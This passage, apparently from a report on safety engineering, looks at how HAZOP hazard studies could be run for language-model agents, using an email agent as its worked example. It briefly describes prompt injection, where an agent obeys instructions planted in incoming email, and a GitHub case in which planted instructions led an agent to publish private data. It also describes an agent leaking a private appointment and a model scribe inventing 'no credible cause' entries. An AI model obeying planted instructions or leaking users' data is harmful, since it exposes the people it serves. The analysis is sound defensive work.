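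The higher figure may be a better guide to a HAZOP scribe's work, because the scribe condenses a long discussion into a few lines and so decides which details matter. One of Wu and colleagues' models dropped the 33 metres. If a model similarly dropped "on cold mornings" from an entry about pump A, an engineer could fit the wrong alarm.

In *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, the process safety firm Kenexis makes a commercial argument, that senior staff spend a great deal of time on meetings and manual documentation. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that a model would record the right things. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) is an Idaho National Laboratory case study in which AI helped write a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis. That task relied on digital engineering information, whereas a HAZOP scribe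 works from a conversation in which people interrupt each other and change their minds.

Full recording may be the most attractive use, because a model could cheaply write every entry from a transcript. But it might also write "no credible cause" for a question that nobody discussed. That would be worse than a blank entry, because an auditor would take it as evidence that the team had considered the question. To prevent this, the company could require each entry to cite the supporting passage in the transcript, and leave the entry blank if there is none.

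People may also speak less freely when a microphone is on, particularly if they fear a lawyer will read the transcript after an accident. The company could delete the recording once the team has approved the worksheet, but it could not then check entries against it later.

Scribing is easier to test than hazard identification, because the audio shows what people said. A company could have a model and an experienced scribe write up the same ten discussions, then ask an engineer who doesn't know which is which to check both against the audio. The engineer should count wrong causes, missing conditions and invented entries separately, because an invented safeguard is more dangerous than clumsy wording.

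### Running the discussion

Researchers have also tested language models as facilitators of human groups, though in decision tasks rather than hazard studies. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, reports a pre-registered experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Members held different pieces of information, and a group could identify the right answer only by combining them (a "hidden profile" task). Groups had either no facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

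Groups shared more information when GPT-4o facilitated, mainly because the least engaged members participated more. But neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on the final decision. The increase in participation is encouraging for hazard studies, where a quiet operator may be the only person who knows about a problem, but the people in charge of a study also need to know whether the extra discussion improves its results.

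A later experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), gave a better result. With a language model as facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent) chose the correct candidate, against 33 per cent of groups without one. The number of correct decisions was 26 both for a version of the facilitator that worked at the level of individuals and for one that worked at the level of the group. The model's help multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.7, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.3.

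The two experiments used different tasks, so the better result doesn't necessarily mean that models became better facilitators. Both tasks also had a right answer, whereas a HAZOP team has to keep looking without knowing how much is left to find. The 33 per cent figure comes from groups with no facilitator. To justify replacing a HAZOP leader, a model would have to do at least as well as a competent person.

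A model would also need to detect things that may never appear in a transcript, such as an operator's frown or a team that has stopped concentrating. Cameras might help, but few teams would welcome them. For now, it makes more sense to have a model assist a human leader. It could alert the leader when the operator hasn't spoken for an hour, or let people type a concern privately while someone else is talking, which would also prevent some ideas from being lost while people wait their turn.

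Some of the leader's duties involve dealing with the manager more than running the meeting. The leader asks for more time, refuses to start with out-of-date drawings and, under the 2016 edition of IEC 61882, signs the report. A model could draft the request for more time, but the manager could ignore it or have someone rewrite the model's instructions so that it no longer drafts such requests, whereas a human leader can refuse to sign the report.

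## Who could lead hazard workshops on language models and agents

A leader who can refuse to sign a report must understand the system well enough to know when to refuse. This is harder when the system is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses tools, such as a calendar or an email account, to carry out a person's request. People have led HAZOP studies of chemical plants since the 1960s, but agents are too new for anyone to have decades of practice studying them, so a company has to choose among people who each have only some of the skills the job needs.

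### What researchers have tried

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for machines that contain machine-learning models. The researchers tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it. HILLS divides the system into the vehicle as a whole, the process of building its image-recognition model, and the layers inside that model. At the vehicle level, they applied the guide word NO to the camera's signal and found that the vehicle could drift off course without it. At the model-building level, they traced poor recognition to people who had mislabelled the training pictures. They also added guide words, such as PERTURBED for data that an attacker has altered.

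HILLS assumes that an expert team already exists, and Qi and colleagues don't say who led theirs. They call the choice of guide words quite subjective, since two experts may pick different words and arrive at the same cause. The leader's choice of words matters more for a new kind of system, because practitioners haven't had fifty years to learn which words work for it.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's analysis of Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. The team tested what Codex could do before looking for hazards, because people did not yet understand how such models fail. The test results influenced the hazard ratings. For example, the team rated the use of Codex to help build a weapons system as catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified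 tasks. A team that copied this rating into a study of a current model would be relying on a limit that no longer holds. Whoever leads such a study has to ask when somebody last tested each claim about what the model can't do.

Other researchers used STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024) applied it to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, a controller for insulin injections, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that an AI system's role can change. The sepsis system is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on its warnings, the software in effect controls the doctors. Mylius (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025) examined an agent that does research tasks inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Doshi, Hong and colleagues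 (*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, 2026) examined an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar.

| Study | Who did the analysis | What other people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Leader not named | The method assumes a team of experts |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | Staff at OpenAI; leader not named | They recommend a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law |
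| Rismani and colleagues | The lead author | Sepsis: a meeting with developers. Insulin: monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months. Images: eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |
| Mylius | Mylius, from published descriptions | Reviewers commented on the work |
| Doshi and colleagues | The researchers | No workshop described |

None of these studies compared one leader with another. Rismani and colleagues come closest. They warn that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest that several analysts, chosen for their differences, do the same analysis and compare their lists of hazards. But in most of the studies one person or a small group worked at a desk, so they provide little evidence about who could run a meeting with a defensive designer in it.

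Leaders guided discussion more in two other projects. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports one of them, a workshop that met on three consecutive days. The lead researcher began with an overview of recent developments, after which fixed groups imagined future uses of agents, then the risks, then possible remedies. The overview gave everyone a shared vocabulary, though it may also have anchored them to the leader's concerns. The participants had no design to examine, so nobody could check whether they had covered a whole system.

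*The Perils of Agency* (2026) contains a script for interviewing agent developers. The interviewer leads each developer through a "bow-tie" diagram, which has a risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For every cause, the interviewer asks what the developer has done to prevent it. These are good questions for a HAZOP leader too, but the developer begins by choosing a risk they have already tried to reduce, so the exercise is unlikely to reveal one that nobody has thought of.

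### One part of an email agent

Suppose a company plans to give its office staff an agent that can search a user's mailbox and files, look up contacts and send email. The leader chooses "send the email the user asked for to the recipient the user named" as the part for the team to examine. BSI allows a part to be a step in a sequence of operations, so this step can be a part just as a length of pipe can. Its properties are the email, the sending, the user's request and the recipient. The designer, a member of the office staff and the engineer who maintains the agent attend the workshop.

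The matrix below gives one deviation for each combination of three guide words with these properties.

| | The email | Sending | The user's request | The recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTHER THAN | The agent attaches last year's budget | It posts a public link to the file instead | It acts on an old request from earlier in the conversation | The email goes to the wrong Sam |
| AS WELL AS | Private details go out with the budget | It also deletes the original message | It also obeys instructions in an incoming email | Everyone on an old thread gets a copy |
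| BEFORE | It sends the budget before the figures are final | It sends before the user has seen the draft | It sends before the user has finished explaining | It sends before checking which Sam the user means |

The leader starts by applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the recipient. A user has typed "Send Sam the budget", and the contact list has one Sam in finance and another at a supplier. The designer explains that the agent picks the Sam the user emailed most recently, which surprises the staff member, who expected it to ask. The written intent, "the recipient the user named", could mean any contact who matches the name or the person the user had in mind. On the first reading, an email to the supplier's Sam is not a deviation even if the user meant the one in finance, so the team would have nothing to record.

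The leader should leave the choice between the two readings to the designer and the managers, because a leader who decided how the agent ought to behave would then have to defend that decision while trying to stay neutral. The leader can ask the designer what the agent should do when two contacts match, have the scribe add the answer to the intent, and check that the staff member accepts it. If the designer and the staff member can't agree, the scribe records the question with the name of the person who must answer it, and the team examines both readings.

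Applying the guide word AS WELL AS to the contents of the email leads to the accident that Doshi and colleagues use as their example. A user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for in its email to colleagues. The leak comes from combining a tool that reads the calendar with one that sends email, without any attack or tool failure.

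The guideword AS WELL AS, applied to the user's request, raises the possibility that the agent also obeys someone else. The agent reads incoming email, so an outsider can send it instructions. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which planted instructions caused an agent to publish private data.

The designer says that the model ignores such instructions. The maintenance engineer agrees, and the staff member has never thought about it. A leader could easily mistake this for consensus, though nobody has explained what would stop the agent or described a test, and nobody in the room works on security. The leader should point out these gaps, have the scribe leave the row open instead of writing "no credible cause", and invite a security specialist to the next session.

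Applying the guide word BEFORE shows that the design intent leaves out whether the user sees the email before it is sent. The designer treats the typed request as approval, but the staff member expected a preview. This is worth settling because a user can't reliably take back an email once it has arrived.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent ask for confirmation, but too many requests can be worse than a few. Doshi and colleagues point out that people get used to them and tire of them. If the team adds a confirmation for each of the twelve cells, users will soon click "yes" without reading. The leader should therefore keep a list of every confirmation the team proposes and, at the end of the part, ask which ones deserve the user's attention. Doshi and colleagues suggest, for example, asking only when the recipient is outside the company.

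Teams can also use guide words to find gaps in rules that engineers have already written. Doshi and colleagues propose a rule that the calendar agent must email every attendee directly after each use of the tool that changes an event. If the change failed because the calendar service was down, an agent following the rule as worded would still email everyone about the new time. Applying BEFORE to the notification prompts the team to ask whether the email could go out before the change has taken effect.

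One group used a program called Alloy to check a simplified model of its system and confirmed that the agent couldn't break the safety rules when the safeguards were in place. That is useful, but it shows only that the safeguards enforce the rules. A team still has to ask whether the rules are right.

### Does a general-purpose model have a design intent?

A sceptic could object that the email example is too easy because it starts with a written intent. A general-purpose language model answers questions, writes code and plans holidays, and its developer never specified what it should do for most requests. Even a better leader couldn't apply the guide words to those requests, because there is no intent to depart from.

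Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with a specific task because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which concerns structured arguments that an AI system is safe, says it is unclear which hazardous events people should identify for the most advanced systems. BSI also advises using methods other than HAZOP at the concept stage, when no detailed design exists.

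Companies deploy agents with permissions, tools and written instructions, which together describe much of what the agent should do. BSI also defines design intent as the designer's desired or specified range of behaviour, so the standard allows more than one correct behaviour. The email agent could word a message in many ways within that range.

Rismani and colleagues faced the same problem with image generators, which people can use for almost anything. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for judging whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they limited the analysis to making and publishing one specific output, such as a storyboard. They could then easily see where a hazard such as publishing false content could be controlled, including at the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. A HAZOP leader could similarly choose the ten tasks in which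 an agent could do the most harm and treat each as a part.

However, an agent's permissions may allow much more than anyone wants it to do. The email agent might need one folder but have access to the whole mailbox. A leader should ask for the intended behaviour before the list of permissions, because a team that sees the permissions first may write an intent to match them. Any difference between the two is a finding, and removing an unnecessary permission is often the easiest safeguard available.

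An agent can also cause harm while following its design intent. If a user asks for an email that pretends to come from a bank, and the agent sends it to the person the user named, it has done what the design intent describes, so the team will not find the harm by applying OTHER THAN and AS WELL AS. BSI expects the design requirements to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as use, so the leader can have the designer add what the agent must refuse. Deciding what it must refuse takes lawyers and policy staff, which is a good reason to follow the advice of Khlaaf and colleagues on who should be on the team.

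The agent's behaviour may change while the intent stays the same. If a company replaces the model but keeps the same tools and instructions, the new model may do things the old one could not. Rismani and colleagues identify this as a source of hazards that analysts of older kinds of system do not typically consider. BSI recommends periodic reviews to deal with "creeping change" in any system, but a company can replace a model overnight. The leader should therefore list in the report the changes that would reopen the study, such as a new model, an extra tool or a wider permission.

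On balance, the objection is right about a model that nobody has yet put to a particular use, but not about the email agent. For such a model, testing its capabilities first, as OpenAI did with Codex, makes more sense than reading out guide words. An agent that can browse the web and run any program falls between the two. The leader could ask its designer and a user to write down the intent of the same part separately. If they can't agree on one version after half an hour, the company should either use another method for that part or narrow the agent's permissions until they can.

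### Which of the leader's skills carry over

Questioning, staying neutral, drawing out quiet people and insisting on a proper record depend little on knowledge of process plants. The staff member who expected a preview may keep quiet beside a confident designer, just as an operator might. The leader can use the usual methods of asking her directly or asking her before the designer speaks. Records need some adaptation, because instead of a drawing's revision number they have to give the model's version and written instructions, the list of tools and the permissions on the day of the meeting.

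A leader also needs to know the subject to notice that an expert is missing. A process engineer notices that a team needs an electrician because she knows what a power cut does to pumps, but she will not notice that it needs a security specialist unless she knows that outsiders can plant instructions for an agent in an email. At the start of each part, the leader could use a list of roles to check whether the question needs someone from security, law, policy or another field, and whether that person is in the room. This would help, but the list would include only the kinds of expertise that somebody thought of in advance, so it is not as good as knowing the subject.

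The leader also needs enough vocabulary to tell when an answer doesn't address the question. If she asks what prevents the agent from emailing private files, "the model knows not to do that" and "a separate program blocks the email" sound equally reassuring to an outsider, but the second is a much stronger safeguard. Doshi and colleagues want something independent of the agent to enforce the rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following them. A leader with little technical knowledge could catch many weak answers by asking, for every deviation, what would stop it if the model made a mistake.

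Judging whether a deviation is credible is different too. An engineer can often work out from the pressures whether liquid could flow backwards through a pump, but nobody can work out in the same way whether a model will ever pick the wrong Sam, and the same request may produce different results on different days. The team can test the model, but the leader must ask how many times. If the agent makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent range is roughly three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an agent that sends 2,000 emails a week would send about 60 to the wrong person.

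A workshop leader from the process industry may know dozens of accidents like the one at Flixborough, but hardly any of them will help with an email agent, so the leader has to learn about a new set of incidents. The standard makes the search for earlier incidents optional, but for agents it should be a fixed part of the preparation, because the leader can't rely on memory. Companies may not publish their near misses, so the leader should also ask the maintenance engineer what has already gone wrong in testing.

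The last thing to rebuild is the design representation, because agents have no standard equivalent of a piping diagram. Robot engineers have solved a similar problem. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes each of a robot's tasks by what must be true before it starts, when it ends and throughout. The team then applies guide words to each condition. For a robot that helps elderly patients stand up, nine conditions and six guide words give 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word NO gives the deviation in which the robot is not there, and the patient tries to stand without support and falls.

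The same description would suit the email agent:

- before it sends, exactly one contact matches the name and the user has seen the draft;
- afterwards, that contact has the email and nobody else does;
- throughout, the agent opens only the files that the request needs.

If someone had written these conditions down, the questions about the two Sams and the preview would have come up before the meeting. Guiochet also draws diagrams of the messages that pass between the person and the robot, and reports that doctors and mechanical engineers could follow them. An office worker probably could too. But he accepts that analysts can interpret the same guide word differently and that a study's success depends greatly on the analyst's ability, so a study with better diagrams still needs a good leader.

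The leader must also remember that agents tend to fail in the interactions between parts. BSI warns that a HAZOP study examines parts individually, whereas a serious hazard sometimes involves several of them. A team can overcome this by following a deviation's effects from one part to the next, but BSI says teams often don't. In the clinic example, a team that studied "read the calendar" on Monday and "send email" on Tuesday could pass both and miss a hazard that arises when the agent combines them. The leader should end each part by asking where its output goes next and what else the agent will know by then.

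### Seven kinds of candidate

The table compares the people a company might consider. The entries are judgements based on what these people usually do at work, and any individual may be much better or worse.

| Candidate | Command of a hazard-study method | Knowledge of agents | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP leader from the process industries | Strong, with practice in real meetings | Weak at first | Strong |
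| Software safety engineer | Good, though perhaps more at a desk than in meetings | Good on software, mixed on language models | Good if from another project |
| STPA facilitator | Strong, especially on how parts interact | Mixed | Good if from another project |
| Red-team lead | Weak on covering every part | Strong on attacks and misuse | Weak if the team has already tested this agent |
| Incident-review leader | Good at questioning; works back from known events | Good on failures in service | Good unless responsible for running the agent |
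| Developer's own staff | Usually weak | Strongest | Weak |
| Outside evaluator | Varies | Strong on models, limited by access | Strong unless the developer can end the contract |

The process-industry leader may be the easiest to prepare, despite seeming an odd choice. Someone who has led sixty refinery studies has already dealt with dozens of tired teams, and could learn how one agent works in a week or two. A red-team lead, whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses, would spot the planted instructions at once, but might hurry past faults that need no attacker, such as the calendar agent revealing the clinic appointment. Khlaaf and colleagues list red teaming as a way to verify that safeguards work, which seems a better use of it.

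People who lead incident reviews after a service has failed could also lead hazard workshops. They are used to getting engineers to talk about their own mistakes, and a HAZOP leader needs much the same from a defensive designer. But their reviews start from an event that has happened, so they would have to learn to search for ones that haven't. Mylius points out that STPA has a companion method for investigating accidents, which uses the same diagrams of who controls what. A reviewer who knows that method would have less to learn.

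Mylius argues that companies worried about lacking the expertise for STPA can learn it because it is systematic. He recommends a pilot in which one or two people learn the method, which takes a few weeks if they already work in system safety, and then collect details from colleagues who know the system. He cites Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The small amount of staff time is encouraging, but the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight. The pilot also shows what one or two analysts can do with a method, but collecting details from colleagues one at a time doesn't teach anyone to lead a meeting.

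The developer's own staff will often lead the workshops because they are already there. According to Mylius, AI companies' published safety frameworks in 2025 mentioned workshops with experts and internal discussions but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. The staff who know the agent best are needed in the designer's role. A designer who also led the study could answer the question about the two Sams without noticing that the intent was unclear. Even a good leader from outside the project would need the company's support. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies STPA and a method for analysing component failures to image generators, cites two studies of machine-learning practitioners that concluded that safety engineering methods in general need such support.

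Outside evaluators are the most independent candidates but have the least information. Mylius worked from published descriptions and says that an analysis with information from a system's developers would be particularly valuable. An evaluator who can't see the agent's instructions and permissions has no adequate representation of the system for a team to examine. An evaluator working in the developer's offices would see more, but their independence would depend on who pays them, who can end the arrangement and whether they may publish findings the developer dislikes.

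A company that buys its model from a developer has a similar problem whoever leads. When a contractor has designed the system, BSI wants people from both the contractor and the client on the team. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a developer's safety argument for the model itself, but that developers don't currently provide one. If neither the developer's staff nor such a document is available, the leader should have the scribe record that the team treated the model as a component whose behaviour is unknown. The team would then have to look for safeguards outside the model, which is sensible anyway.

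### Pairing two people

No candidate is strong in all three columns, so the natural solution is to appoint two people. An experienced process-industry leader and a scribe who understands agents would meet the standard's wording, which requires technical knowledge only of the scribe. This pair costs no more than an ordinary leader and scribe. However, the scribe is the one person who might notice a bad answer about the model, and may miss it while typing the previous answer.

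The alternative is to add a second leader who doesn't take notes. A four-day study with five team members, a leader and a scribe takes 28 person-days, and a second leader would add four, or about 14 per cent. The first leader would run the meeting, and the second, perhaps a security engineer from a different project, would watch for weak answers and missing experts. They should agree beforehand who ends a discussion. A workable rule is that the first leader ends it but the second may reopen any question once. Without a rule, the designer could appeal to whichever leader seems more sympathetic.

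For an agent with a narrow task, the best choice is probably a software safety engineer who has led real HAZOP studies, with a security specialist as the second leader. Few companies will have such an engineer. The next best choice is probably an experienced HAZOP leader from the process industry, again with a security specialist, because a company can explain an agent to that leader faster than an expert on agents can gain several years' experience of leading meetings. This ranking assumes that the skills of leading a meeting carry over to workshops on agents as well as they seem to, which nobody has tested.

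A company could test its own candidates cheaply. Barrett and colleagues propose ways to check whether a manager understands an AI system before approving it, using the example of a robot maker that wants an agent to write code for its products. Their tests, which they have not tried yet, would assess the manager's ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. To test workshop leaders, an organiser could remove ten details from a written description of the email agent, including the preview, the rule for two matching names and the limit on which files it may open. Each leader would then take a fresh team through the description in a 90-minute session.

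The organiser could count how many of the ten gaps each team found and record whether the leader asked for a security specialist. The counts would be rough, since chance could easily explain why one team found six gaps and another found eight. A leader whose team found only two would be easier to judge. The exercise would take each person 90 minutes.
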